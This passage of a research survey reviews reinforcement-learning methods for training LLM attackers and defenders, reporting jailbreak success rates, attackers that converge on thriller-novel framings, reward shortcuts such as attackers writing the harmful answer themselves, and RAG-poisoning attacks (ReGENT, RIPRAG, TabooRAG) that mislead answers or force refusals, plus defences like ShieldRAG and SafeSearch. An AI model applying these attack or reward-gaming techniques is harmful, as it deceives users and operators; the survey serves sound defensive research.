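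Each goal gives the defender either a safety reward or a helpfulness reward, so no group mixes the two. Normalising the two rewards separately before combining the groups keeps the one with the wider spread from dominating the batch.

Unlike in Self-RedTeam and MAGIC, the attacker in AdvGRPO never rewrites benign prompts, so the defender sees them unchanged. Bullwinkel and colleagues also report co-trained defenders only for single-turn attackers, so the value of multi-turn attacks for training a defender is still unknown.

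### Attack results and transfer

The table shows success rates (%) against GPT-4.1 before and after training. The untrained models received the same attack instructions. The AdvBench goals were held out from training, and HarmBench is a separate benchmark.

| Attacker | Turns | AdvBench: untrained | AdvBench: trained | HarmBench: untrained | HarmBench: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 15.8 | 72.5 | 29.0 | 69.5 |
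| Qwen2.5-7B | Up to 5 | 27.5 | 90.0 | 37.0 | 84.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1 | 23.3 | 79.1 | 33.0 | 79.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Up to 5 | 59.1 | 90.0 | 60.0 | 91.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, with reasoning | 1 | 0.0 | 79.1 | 0.5 | 71.0 |

Training mattered more than model size. The trained 7B model succeeded far more often than the untrained 14B model, and with training the reasoning model went from achieving almost none of the goals to achieving most of them.

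The multi-turn 14B attacker also worked on three models it had never trained against. On HarmBench goals, it succeeded 82.0% of the time against Phi-4-mini, 88.5% against Llama-3.1-8B and 86.0% against Gemma-2-9B. Single-turn attacks from the same model succeeded 61.0% to 68.5% of the time. SEMA, an earlier method that writes every turn before seeing any answers, did slightly better than AdvGRPO on AdvBench for two of the three models but worse on HarmBench for all three. Both methods trained on AdvBench goals, so reading the answers may help an attacker with unfamiliar goals. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test untrained attackers on these three models, so it is unclear how much training contributed to these rates.

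All these rates come from the HarmBench classifier, which makes many mistakes. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia et al., 2026) compared eight automated judges on the same 1,040 answers to GCG attacks. The HarmBench classifier missed 21 of the 48 answers that one researcher had labelled as successes, and wrongly counted 6 others as successes. If it made similar errors here, AdvGRPO's true success rates would be higher than reported. However, GCG's token suffixes and AdvGRPO's fluent prompts draw different kinds of answers, so the errors may differ. Classifier errors are unlikely to explain gains as large as those in the table.

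### Safety and benign compliance

The next table compares Qwen2.5-7B defenders. AdvGame, an earlier co-training system, trains separate attacker and defender models using comparisons between pairs of outputs. The first four numeric columns give attack success rates (%), and the last two give the percentage of benign prompts answered.

| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest | Benign: WildJailbreak | Benign: XSTest |
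|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 85.9 | 39.3 | 23.7 | 99.2 | 95.6 |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8 | 41.1 | 36.6 | 22.0 | 98.4 | 82.8 |
| AdvGame | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 | 1.2 | 94.4 | 81.2 |
| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | 8.1 | 31.7 | 25.7 | 2.0 | 95.6 | 95.6 |
| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 4.7 | 21.2 | 24.0 | 1.7 | 88.8 | 93.6 |

With the 14B attacker, AdvGRPO's defender matches AdvGame's on HarmBench but is much weaker on WildJailbreak and DAN, two sets of disguised attacks. Its clearest advantage is on XSTest's plainly worded benign questions. However, it refuses 11.2% of WildJailbreak's benign prompts, which imitate the style of attacks, twice as many as AdvGame's defender. This is probably because AdvGRPO trains the defender only on plain benign prompts. In the test by Wen and colleagues, such training also led to refusals of attack-style benign prompts.

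Bullwinkel and colleagues then removed one part of the method at a time and trained each version three times for 300 steps. The table gives mean attack success rates (%) with standard deviations, and the mean percentage of XSTest questions answered.

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.9 ± 1.2 | 21.8 ± 5.4 | 22.9 ± 5.8 | 95.6 |
| Scores added before normalising | 5.9 ± 5.0 | 30.4 ± 14.9 | 27.3 ± 4.3 | 96.8 |
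| Switching models every step | 6.0 ± 1.8 | 22.9 ± 6.6 | 28.2 ± 5.9 | 96.3 |
| Attacker not trained beforehand | 7.1 ± 1.5 | 32.1 ± 16.9 | 29.4 ± 6.0 | 96.9 |

The full method has the lowest average on every safety test, but there were only three runs and their results varied widely, so the differences are suggestive at best. There is also a plausible reason why training the attacker beforehand would help. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that when both models start untrained, the defender quickly dominates because weak attacks are easy to deflect, which leaves little variation in its rewards to learn from. The defender that faced the 14B attacker was also safer than the one that faced the 7B attacker on all four tests in the previous table, though each result comes from a single run.

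### Uncensored models as attackers

One reason to consider a model without safeguards as the attacker is that an attacker has to be willing to attack. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested models whose safeguards had been removed by three methods. Abliteration removes a direction in the model's internal activations associated with refusal. GRP-Obliteration uses GRPO to reward the model for complying with harmful requests. The third method is supervised fine-tuning, which they applied to GPT-4o.

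Qwen2.5-14B allows a direct comparison, because the study includes its original, uncensored and trained versions. The table gives success rates (%) against GPT-4.1.

| Qwen2.5-14B | AdvBench, 1 turn | HarmBench, 1 turn | AdvBench, multi-turn | HarmBench, multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23.3 | 33.0 | 59.1 | 60.0 |
| Uncensored by GRP-Obliteration | 22.5 | 25.5 | 52.5 | 55.0 |
| Trained with AdvGRPO | 79.1 | 79.5 | 90.0 | 91.0 |

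Removing the safeguards did not improve the attacks. The other uncensored models mostly did worse. An abliterated Llama-3.1-8B succeeded on about 14% of goals in one turn, and the uncensored GPT-4o on 2.5% of AdvBench goals and 6.5% of HarmBench goals. A model that is willing to write an attack evidently isn't thereby skilled at disguising a request or exploiting a particular target's weaknesses.

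A good procedure can supply some of that skill. When the uncensored GPT-4o followed Crescendo, a published method for escalating a request over several turns, its success rate on AdvBench rose from 11.6% to 45.8%. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) removed the safeguards from 22 models and had them follow four published attack procedures against a range of targets, in more than 600 pairings. Average success rose almost in line with the attacker's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, and fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. Uncensored models can therefore be good attackers if they are capable enough and have a procedure to follow. These results are consistent with those of Bullwinkel and colleagues, whose uncensored models were mostly small and usually had only general instructions.

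Removing safeguards can still make it easier to start training. Liu, Jiang and colleagues found that starting from an abliterated Llama reduced the Self-RedTeam attacker's refusal rate from 25.3% to 7.2%. But reinforcement learning can overcome even near-total refusal if the reward covers the model's reasoning, as happened with Qwen3.5-9B.

Training also helps much stronger models. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-Red from GPT-5.5, then had both attack a coding agent in ten data-theft tasks with the same tools. The two models made similar progress on the easier tasks, but on the harder ones GPT-5.5 stalled while GPT-Red kept finding successful attacks.

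### Attacks that converge on one story

AdvGRPO's attackers became successful but repetitive. The trained 14B single-turn attacker almost always presented the harmful request as research for a thriller or crime novel, changing little except the wording. In the Self-RedTeam study, an attacker trained against a fixed defender also converged on detailed stories.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two remedies that act on token entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens. The first, adapted from *PISmith*, adds an entropy bonus during training if entropy falls too low. The bonus applies only to the first five tokens, where the attacker usually commits to a strategy, and grows when attacks are failing. The second, called OPEFO, rescales the training updates so that those raising entropy balance those lowering it.

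They trained three attackers identically for 200 steps, apart from the remedy, and had each write eight attacks for every test goal.

| Measure | No remedy | Entropy bonus | OPEFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final token entropy | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| Attack success rate (%) | 83.9 | 73.4 | 83.8 |
| Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Difference in meaning (higher is more varied) | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

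The entropy bonus made the attacker's wording more varied but reduced its success rate by about ten percentage points. The attacks included screenplays, documentaries and training courses, but nearly all placed the request in a harmless fictional or professional setting. Raising the maximum bonus from 0.1 to 0.15 made the attacker's output incoherent. OPEFO kept entropy stable and preserved the success rate, but the attacker continued to write about thrillers.

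Both remedies encourage the attacker to vary its wording, but the reward still favours whichever strategy already works. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest rewarding new strategies directly or giving the attacker several sets of instructions, but they tested neither. The attacker's narrow range of strategies may also limit what a defender trained alongside it learns.

Training against several defenders may make attacks more varied where extra randomness does not. In early versions of GPT-Red's training, Wallace and colleagues found that an attacker facing a single defender often settled on a narrow class of attacks. An attacker facing many defenders with different strengths learned to probe for each one's weaknesses. They also trained one attacker against nine fixed defenders and tested the attacks that succeeded against one defender on the other eight. These attacks did not always transfer,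 which suggests that the attacker had learned different attacks for different models.

### A simpler reward with more varied instructions

Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at NVIDIA used a much simpler reward in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*. Their attacker, Qwen3-8B, receives −0.2 if the program can't extract an attack from its output, 0 if the attack is properly formatted but fails, and 1 if it succeeds. The goals come from garak, an open-source tool that tests language models for vulnerabilities.

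The variety comes from the attacker's instructions instead of its reward. For each goal, a larger model wrote specific examples, ways to disguise the request, and five yes-or-no questions for judging the answer. Combining the examples and disguises produced 36,220 training instructions. The training goals included insults, threats and software product keys, while the held-out goals included malware and code that imports nonexistent packages.

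The best attacker, chosen by its performance on the training goals, succeeded 85% of the time on new instructions for those goals, compared with 33.89% for the untrained model. On the held-out goals, it succeeded 29.35% of the time, compared with 20.87% for the untrained model. The held-out test is more demanding because garak's detectors judged success, and the attacker had not trained on those detectors or goals. Another version, trained against a different target, reached 37.8% on the held-out goals, but choosing it for that result would overstate the gain a user could expect. All the results come from single training runs.

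GRPO normalises rewards within each group, so even the small penalty for malformed attacks strongly discourages them. If one attack in a group of four is malformed and the others fail, the raw rewards are −0.2, 0, 0 and 0. After normalisation, the malformed attack has an advantage of −1.73, equal in magnitude to the advantage of a lone success among four attacks. However, the three levels give every well-formed failure the same reward, whereas AdvGRPO's graded scores can distinguish between them. No experiment here compares the two rewards on the same attacker and goals, so the higher success rates in the AdvGRPO study are not evidence that its reward is better.

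Padmakumar and colleagues also tried adding a reward for attacks that differed in meaning from a set written by the untrained model. In one setting, this produced more varied attacks and a higher success rate on held-out goals, but a slightly lower one on the training goals. Training collapsed in another setting.

### Rewards without a real failure

An attacker learns to repeat whatever its reward function scores as success. A false reward can be especially damaging when the target is strong, because if every other attack in the group fails, GRPO reinforces only the one that was wrongly rewarded.

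An attacker can take a shortcut by writing the harmful answer itself. Bullwinkel and colleagues often saw this in multi-turn training, so they use a fixed rule that sets the prompt reward to zero if the attacker's text contains signs of an answer, such as code blocks or numbered lists. Wallace and colleagues reject attacks that already contain the harmful material and only ask the target to translate it or change its form. The defender can also exploit the judge by answering in a language that the judge scores less reliably. AdvGRPO gives the defender zero reward if the goal is in English but more than 30% of the letters in its answer are non-Latin.

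Attackers can also learn other shortcuts when the detector is simple. In early trials by Padmakumar and colleagues, the malware detector checked only whether the answer contained code. The attacker learned to ask for a "script for security purposes", which often produced code without any malware. In GPT-Red's training, one target was told never to output symbols or pictograms. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, which made the automated check report a violation. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), an attacker could choose the text it had to make the target produce. It learned to repeat a string many times, which made the target more likely to echo it.

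A reward for relevant, harmful and detailed answers also does not measure whether they are correct. *Fool's Gold* (2026) tested this gap with a defence that teaches a model to give convincing but flawed answers if someone removes its safeguards. The paper then used GRP-Obliteration, whose reward AdvGRPO adapts, to train the model to comply. The average reward reached 0.854, yet more than half the answers had fatal flaws. Without the defence, about 7% to 8% did, so the gap may be small for ordinary targets.

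*Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (Liu, Kemik and colleagues, 2026) examines two sources of false reward in attacks on safety filters for financial services. In one task, the attacker has to hide a given piece of personal data, such as a phone number, from a detector. If the attacker leaves the number out or changes a digit, the detector won't find the original number and the attack will look successful. The program therefore has to confirm that the exact data is still present, even if disguised.

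In a comparison on 800 cases, an earlier language-model checker wrongly reported the data as present in 13.5% of the cases where it was absent, and as absent in 11.0% of the cases where it was present. A specialised model called Jev reduced these error rates to 2.5% and 3.0%. The first kind of error rewards the attacker for a fake attack, and the second withholds reward for a real attack when the checker fails to recognise disguised data.

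A judge can also give credit for the wrong failure. For example, an attacker trying to make a banking assistant recommend an unsuitable investment might instead get it to reveal a customer's address. That is a real fault, but rewarding it doesn't reliably teach the attacker to elicit unsuitable investment advice. Liu, Kemik and colleagues found 274 attacks that their judge, Claude Opus 4.8, had counted as successful even though its own explanations suggested that they didn't match the goal. One researcher reviewed all 274 and confirmed that none had achieved the goal.

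Jev rejected 223 of these 274 false successes (81.4%). Part of that result may come from general strictness, because Jev also rejected about a third of all the successes that Opus reported in a separate, broader comparison. The 274 cases were selected because they looked suspicious, so they do not show how common such errors are. Liu, Kemik and colleagues did not retrain the attacker with corrected rewards, so they could not measure how much the false rewards had affected its learning.

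## Attackers that write the retrieved documents

An attacker can leave the user's harmless question alone and write a document that the retriever will find and that will change the answer. In the notation used earlier, an attacker who adds document d′ to the collection D succeeds when

d′ ∈ R(q, D ∪ {d′}) and F(q, R(q, D ∪ {d′}), P) = the attacker's chosen answer.

The overall success rate is the share of questions for which the retriever finds the document, multiplied by the share of those questions for which the answer then changes. A poorly designed retrieval reward can ruin the document. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) describes training Mistral 7B to reword a malicious document so that a retriever would find it, with rewards for keeping the content and for resembling the question. In early runs the model copied the question, so the researchers had to add a penalty for copying.

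### ReGENT: changing a few words

*The Silent Saboteur* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2025) starts with a document that supports the attacker's answer but ranks too low to reach the model. The attacker, ReGENT, replaces a few words in the document until the retriever picks it. ReGENT can read the collection and add a document, but can't edit existing ones. It sees the system's answers and the three documents used for each answer, but not the documents' scores.

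Since the target reveals no scores, Song and colleagues first train a surrogate, a retriever of their own that imitates the target's. They collect the target's top documents for 6,837 queries and then refine the surrogate on 20 more examples. The attack itself proceeds one word at a time:

1. The program chooses a word to replace, favouring words that strongly affect the relevance score and positions where earlier changes paid off.
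2. A small neural network selects a replacement from a list of similar words, with some preference for words in the question.
3. The change earns a reward, and PPO updates the network.

The reward for each step is

r = λ × (change in relevance) + g − penalty.

The surrogate supplies the relevance score. To obtain g, the program puts the document into the language model's prompt, and a language model rates from 0 to 1 how much the answer draws on the document. The penalty applies only if the document's meaning differs too much from the original. Both main terms are graded, like AdvGRPO's scores.

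Song and colleagues call this a black-box attack, but g depends on running chosen documents through the target's own language model. An outsider could do that only if they knew which model the service uses and had separate access to it.

They tested attacks on 100 factual questions from MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million web passages, and 100 controversial topics from Britannica's ProCon pages, with about 2,000 documents. An attack succeeds if it makes the answer to a factual question wrong or changes the answer's stance on a controversial topic. Each attack added one document. The table gives percentages for Llama-3-8B.

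| Attack | Factual: retrieved | Changed once retrieved | Overall | Stance: retrieved | Changed once retrieved | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReGENT | 65 | 69.2 | 45 | 79 | 59.4 | 47 |
| Plain statement of the false answer | 84 | 47.6 | 40 | 88 | 43.2 | 38 |
| Injected instruction | 99 | 33.3 | 33 | 100 | 61.0 | 61 |
| Injected instruction to ignore the other documents | 92 | 45.6 | 42 | 98 | 100.0 | 98 |

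ReGENT's overall success rates were similar with Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o, between 40% and 44%. On factual questions, it succeeded on only five more questions in a hundred than a single sentence stating the false answer, a difference that could be due to chance. On controversial topics, a crude instruction did twice as well as ReGENT.

ReGENT's clearer advantage is that its documents look normal. Three people rated them 4.49 out of 5 for naturalness on factual questions, compared with 1.68 and 1.50 for the two kinds of injected instruction. They rated documents only for the 17 factual questions and 49 topics on which all three attacks had succeeded. They did not rate the plain false statement, which might also have looked natural.

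The edits change only about 3% to 5% of the words, but this is also measured against the attacker's own draft. For factual questions, GPT-4o wrote that draft to contain the false answer, and Song and colleagues kept generating drafts until one ranked outside the top three. A real attacker could use a draft that ranked well immediately, without any reinforcement learning.

Most of ReGENT's gain came from imitating the retriever. Success on factual questions fell from 45% to 21% without the refined surrogate, but only to 40% without g. Training the surrogate took about four hours on one or two data-centre GPUs, and each document then took one to fifteen minutes.

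### RIPRAG: learning from a closed system

The attacker in *RIPRAG* can add documents and ask questions, and knows only that the target is a question-answering system with a database. It doesn't see which documents the system retrieved. For each question, a small language model writes one or three documents, which are added to the database before the attacker asks the question. The success reward is 1 if the system gives the attacker's chosen answer and 0 otherwise.

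A yes-or-no reward of this kind is sparse, so RIPRAG adds a second reward for similarity. The formula takes the smallest of three numbers: the document's BM25 score against the question, a fixed cap, and an indicator that is 1 if the document contains the chosen answer and 0 if it doesn't. The total is a weighted average,

reward = λ × success + (1 − λ) × similarity.

RIPRAG also compares documents across the whole batch of questions, whereas GRPO compares only documents for the same question. This is partly because the program inserts all the documents for a question together, so they receive the same success reward. Suppose a batch holds two questions with three documents each, and the attack succeeds on one question. The three documents for that question receive 1, and the other three receive 0. Comparing documents for the same question, as GRPO does, would show no difference in success.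 Across the batch, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the successful documents get an advantage of +1 and the others −1. However, a document can earn credit merely because its question was easy.

The experiments used questions from Natural Questions (NQ), HotpotQA and MS MARCO. The next table gives success rates (%) against Qwen3-8B with three inserted documents, to show how much each part contributed. PoisonedRAG here is the black-box version, which puts the question into each document and involves no training.

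| Method | NQ | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 52 | 75 | 48 |
| RIPRAG | 72 | 82 | 78 |
| RIPRAG without the success reward | 48 | 76 | 20 |
| RIPRAG without the similarity reward | 9 | 24 | 6 |
| RIPRAG with GRPO | 17 | 61 | 14 |

An attacker trained only on whether its attacks succeeded did far worse than the untrained method. The similarity reward, which the researchers designed from what they already knew about poisoned documents, makes learning possible. Adding the target's feedback on whether attacks succeeded then gains another 6 to 58 percentage points, though it makes little difference on HotpotQA.

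RIPRAG did best against the more elaborate retriever. Against a system that combines two embedding models with a reranker, a single RIPRAG document succeeded on 87% to 100% of questions when GLM4-9B wrote the answers, compared with 26% to 53% for PoisonedRAG. With the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, RIPRAG's rates were 49% to 55%. One document sometimes worked better than three, probably because each training batch covered more questions when only one document was used per question.

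Changing the search query weakened RIPRAG, but not reliably. With GLM4-9B on NQ, having a model rewrite the question before the search reduced the attack's success rate from 94% to 76%. HyDE, which searches with a hypothetical answer instead of the question, reduced it to 58%. RobustRAG, which has the model answer from each document separately and then combines the answers, was the strongest defence. It held RIPRAG's success rate to between 14% and 36% across the datasets, even with three poisoned documents.

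RIPRAG's reward does not measure how natural the text is, and the resulting documents read unnaturally. In one published example, about which of two writers was born first, the document opens by announcing which answer it is meant to produce, gives both birth years correctly, and then draws the wrong conclusion from them. Any human editor would notice, and a simple program might too, because the document repeats the question word for word. *CamoDocs* (Jung, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that such copying makes poisoned documents easy to filter. Its attack avoids this by hiding the false material among harmless passages, and it remained effective on average across seven defences.

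RIPRAG needs only modest access, but training typically takes hundreds to thousands of rounds of inserting documents and asking questions. The paper acknowledges that this much interaction could alert the people running the system.

### Documents that cause refusals

A poisoned document can also make a system refuse a harmless question. Maskey and colleagues found that contaminated passages can cause such refusals, and *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how an attacker can cause them deliberately. Its method, TabooRAG, prompts GPT-5.2 to write the document instead of training an attacker. The document contains no instructions but makes the subject of the question look dangerous, discriminatory or legally restricted. The target then refuses on what appear to be its own safety grounds.

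TabooRAG prepares its attack without querying the target, testing each draft on the attacker's own RAG system instead. It keeps a library of strategies that worked there and reuses them for similar questions. The library reduced the average number of drafts per question from 18.8 to 7.3 and raised the refusal rate on GPT-5.2 from 46.3% to 76.3%. The library partly substitutes for training because it lets the attacker learn from earlier questions without changing the attacker's weights.

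Li and colleagues tested 200 questions from each of the three datasets that RIPRAG used, leaving out questions the target could not answer even without an attack. The table gives percentages for GPT-5.2, with one document per question.

| Attack | NQ: retrieved | Refused | MS MARCO: retrieved | Refused | HotpotQA: retrieved | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming | 96.3 | 21.5 | 89.5 | 19.5 | 98.5 | 25.2 |
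| MutedRAG | 94.4 | 5.6 | 81.7 | 2.0 | 100.0 | 4.6 |
| WDoS | 36.1 | 25.0 | 16.3 | 8.5 | 100.0 | 87.7 |
| TabooRAG | 82.4 | 76.3 | 70.6 | 68.5 | 100.0 | 94.5 |

Jamming adds an optimised string of tokens, and MutedRAG adds a harmful instruction that the model is meant to refuse. The retriever nearly always finds these documents, but GPT-5.2 mostly ignores them. WDoS puts an instruction to refuse inside a fake safety warning. It works when it reaches the model, but a filter for injected instructions cut its success to between 0% and 1.3%. TabooRAG still succeeded on 67.8% to 76.0% of questions after the same filter, because its documents contain no instructions and so give the filter little to detect.

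Using a more capable model did not protect against the attack. On NQ, TabooRAG made Llama-3-8B refuse 61.6% of questions and GPT-5.2 refuse 76.3%. Documents prepared against Llama-3-8B alone worked on GPT-5.2 83.3% of the time. Li and colleagues attribute this to safety training that teaches different companies' models to refuse much the same things. If so, an attacker can prepare documents using a small open model and expect them to work on other models.

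*Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) describes an attack whose documents lead the model to give vague, non-committal answers instead of refusing. A monitor that looks for refusals would miss these answers, and so would a judge that gives credit for any polite reply.

### Whether outsiders can place documents

All these experiments assume that the poisoned document is already in the collection. That is reasonable for a service that indexes Wikipedia or Reddit, where strangers can post, but much less so for a company's internal files. Even on an open site, somebody may delete the text before the system indexes it. In a small study in *SilentRetrieval* (2026), with 150 ratings, reviewers judged that 78% of the fluent poisoned passages would survive a review, compared with 12% of those from an older method. The paper treats this as preliminary evidence about how plausible the passages look, since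 nobody tried to get them past real moderators.

The experiments assume less about retrieval. The SafeSearch benchmark guarantees that the misleading page appears in the results, whereas documents written by ReGENT, RIPRAG and TabooRAG had to compete with the rest of the collection. But getting retrieved was easier than it would be in practice. The attacker knew the exact question in advance. The MS MARCO collection consists of short passages, so a short poisoned document is stored whole, while a real web page would be split into pieces, which might separate the false claim from the words that get it retrieved. HotpotQA barely tests retrieval, since even Jamming and MutedRAG reached at least 98% on it.

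When a system searches the open web instead of a fixed collection, an attacker would also have to get a page past the search engine's protections against manipulated rankings before the language model could read it. Search companies have spent decades developing these protections, which is why *ReliabilityRAG* treats a page's position in the results as a sign of reliability.

More elaborate retrieval has had mixed results against these attacks. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) finds that existing attacks lose much of their effect once a system splits documents into chunks and reranks them. Its own attack recovers some of the loss by making each passage understandable on its own and tuning it for several wordings of the question. *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (2026) finds that reranking gives only partial protection. ReGENT still had a success rate above 40% on 50 questions with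 a reranker, and one reranker raised TabooRAG's retrieval rate on NQ from 82.4% to 98.1%.

These findings may be compatible. A reranker reads the question and the passage together, so it should penalise a passage tuned token by token to match an embedding, but it has no obvious reason to penalise a fluent passage about the right subject. If so, attackers that write natural text have the most to gain as retrieval improves. *Can It Reach the Generator?* (2026) proposes measuring an attack separately at the retriever, the reranker and the language model, which would show where each kind of document fails.

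The feedback that trains these attackers is also hard for an outsider to get. RIPRAG's loop needs the system to index each new document before the attacker asks the question, and a change to a public website might take days to reach the index. Operators testing their own systems can avoid this problem by running the loop on a private copy. They can also delete the documents afterwards and check whether a failure came from the search or from the answer. The success rates are therefore better evidence of what a red team could find than of how often outsiders would succeed.

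### Training on the attacker's documents

A common way to make a RAG system more robust is to fine-tune it on questions paired with a fixed set of misleading documents. In *Context-attended Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Multi-step Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue that this adapts poorly to long contexts, where a system has gathered many passages over several searches. Their method, CARE, keeps producing new misleading documents while the system learns.

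A reward model scores whether the system's answer is accurate. CARE revises the documents to lower that score, using "text gradients", which are written criticisms of a text that a language model uses to revise it. CARE then uses reinforcement learning to train the system to raise the score with the revised documents in its context. The two steps alternate, and the documents go from easy to hard. That order serves the same purpose as the curriculum Yin and colleagues gave their attacker. Ren and colleagues report that CARE outperformed other methods on multi-step benchmarks with several kinds of noise.

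Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *ShieldRAG*, train the retriever instead of the model that answers. They are concerned with toxic documents, such as abuse and hate speech, which can make a system repeat the abuse, give a worse answer or refuse. (An unrelated defence, also called *ShieldRAG* (2026), deals with poisoned documents that support false answers.) Labelled toxic text is scarce, so they build an adversary to write it:

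1. GPT-4o rewrites a few thousand toxic examples as harmless text on the same subject.
2. Llama-3-8B learns to do the reverse, and can then turn any harmless passage into a toxic one.
3. A safety scorer rates the new toxic passages, and the generator trains further on them, with the most weight on those that the scorer finds hard.
4. The improved generator writes a fresh batch, which trains the scorer, and the last two steps repeat.

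The retriever then learns to rank passages by both safety and relevance, with a penalty if its rankings move too far from the original ones. The generator's training gives no weight to passages that the scorer rates below a certain level of toxicity, since they may not be toxic at all. This keeps out bad examples, but a weakness of this weighting is that it also doesn't train the generator to write toxic text that the scorer misses completely.

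Yang and colleagues compared ShieldRAG with TrustRAG, which clusters documents and uses a language model to filter them. On HotpotQA under attack, a poisoned document reached the top five results for 99.0% of questions without a defence, 76.2% with TrustRAG and none with ShieldRAG. The right document reached the top five for 75.3% of questions before the attack, 6.9% during it without a defence and 76.2% with ShieldRAG. Averaged over four datasets, Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 42.2% to 9.4% under attack and returned to 42.1% with ShieldRAG. The attack lowered GPT-4o's accuracy less, from 63.3% to 57.1%.

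To see what the adversary contributed, Yang and colleagues trained one version on only the original labelled examples and another on generated text without the repeated rounds. The full method let through fewer poisoned documents and found more of the correct ones than either version in the top one, three and five results. Generating new attacks therefore helped more than training on a fixed set, and updating the generator helped more than using it once. Adding more labelled data was not a substitute, because the share of questions with a poisoned document in first place fell from 8.0% with 2,000 labelled examples to 1.8% with 6,000, but rose to 5.7% with 10,000.

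The comparison with TrustRAG somewhat favors ShieldRAG, because TrustRAG was built to catch false facts, not toxic language. ShieldRAG would probably do badly against false facts, since ReGENT's and RIPRAG's documents are false but not abusive, and a scorer trained on abuse has no basis for rejecting them. Yang and colleagues also tested only existing attacks, which had not been adapted to the new retriever. An attacker rewarded for getting past the safety scorer, as ReGENT is rewarded for getting past the ranking, would be a harder test.

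## From successful attacks to safety training data for search agents

Successful attacks can also become training data for the model that runs a search agent. In *SafeSearch: Do Not Trade Safety for Utility in LLM Search Agents*, Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2026) trained agents on a mixture of adversarial queries and ordinary questions, aiming to make them safer without making them worse at finding answers. Their method is unrelated to the SafeSearch benchmark of Dong and colleagues, despite the shared name. The harm in this setting starts with the user's request rather than with tampered documents.

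### Search agents and harmful requests

Zhan and colleagues first measured how much search adds to the risk by comparing four systems built on the same model. The first answered from memory. The second was a simple RAG system that searched once with the user's exact words. The third was a search agent that could write up to three queries of its own and read three documents for each. The fourth was the same agent after reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers to factual questions. The three systems with search used BM25 on a 2018 copy of Wikipedia.

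The harmful requests came from three test sets. Those in RRB (919 requests) and StrongREJECT (313) are worded plainly, while those in WildTeaming (500) are disguised with techniques such as role play. The table gives the percentage of Qwen2.5-7B's answers that GPT-OSS-20B judged harmful and the percentage of factual questions that Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly. The last row shows the agent after SafeSearch training.

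| System | Harmful: RRB | StrongREJECT | WildTeaming | Correct: TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 16.2 | 14.3 | 81.7 | 39.2 | 19.7 |
| Simple RAG | 44.3 | 51.0 | 87.3 | 48.8 | 30.9 |
| Search agent | 29.1 | 27.3 | 83.9 | 45.5 | 28.1 |
| Agent trained for accuracy | 32.4 | 36.3 | 87.3 | 54.9 | 38.3 |
| Agent with SafeSearch training | 6.7 | 3.3 | 15.6 | 54.9 | 39.8 |

Giving the model a search tool nearly doubled its rate of harmful answers to plain requests, and training for accuracy raised the rate further. Simple RAG was less safe than the untrained agent, probably because it always searches, whereas an agent can choose not to. Disguised requests mostly succeeded even without search, so search could not raise their success rate much. The effect also varied by model. Running Qwen2.5-14B as an agent barely changed its safety, while Mistral-NeMo-Minitron-8B's harmfulness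 on StrongREJECT rose from 1.9% to 11.2%.

On plain requests, harmful answers were most common when the agent had sent at least one unsafe query. This does not prove that unsafe queries cause harmful answers, since a model already inclined to help will also search for what it needs. Blocking unsafe queries is a better test. When Zhan and colleagues did this for the agent trained for accuracy, its harmful answers on RRB fell only from 32.4% to 30.5%. Removing unsafe documents had even less effect. This fits the finding by An and colleagues that most unsafe RAG answers followed safe passages. Nawal and colleagues tried several defences in the retrieval pipeline, and compliance with harmful requests stayed high.

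In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) found that ordinary tests can miss the damage from training for accuracy. Their search-trained Qwen models refused harmful requests about as firmly as the originals, often by searching for something harmless, such as the legal consequences of a crime. But under simple attacks on the search step, the trained models sent far more harmful queries than the originals. The researchers attribute this to the reward, which favours queries that closely match the user's request.

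### A reward for safe and useful answers

SafeSearch training mixes 79,168 factual questions with 12,204 instructions from WildTeaming's training set. The attacks therefore come from a fixed collection written without retrieval, and no attacker adapts to the agent as it learns. The agent searches during training, and PPO updates its weights. The update excludes the retrieved text because the agent did not write it.

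A correct answer to a factual question earns 1, and a badly formatted output loses 0.1. For a WildTeaming instruction, the judge first decides whether the answer is safe. An unsafe answer has a final score s of −1.5. A safe answer scores from 1 to 4 for helpfulness, where 1 is a flat refusal, 2 teaches the user something about safety, 3 partly helps or offers a good alternative, and 4 fully answers the question. For a well-formatted output, the reward is

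r = 0.5 × [s + 0.01 × (v₁ + 0.9v₂ + 0.81v₃)].

Each v is the score of one search query, +1 if the judge considers the query safe and −3.5 if not. Suppose the agent sends a safe query, then an unsafe one, and finally gives a safe answer that scores 3. The query scores add up to 1 − 3.15 = −2.15, and the reward is about 1.49. With two safe queries, the reward would have been about 1.51.

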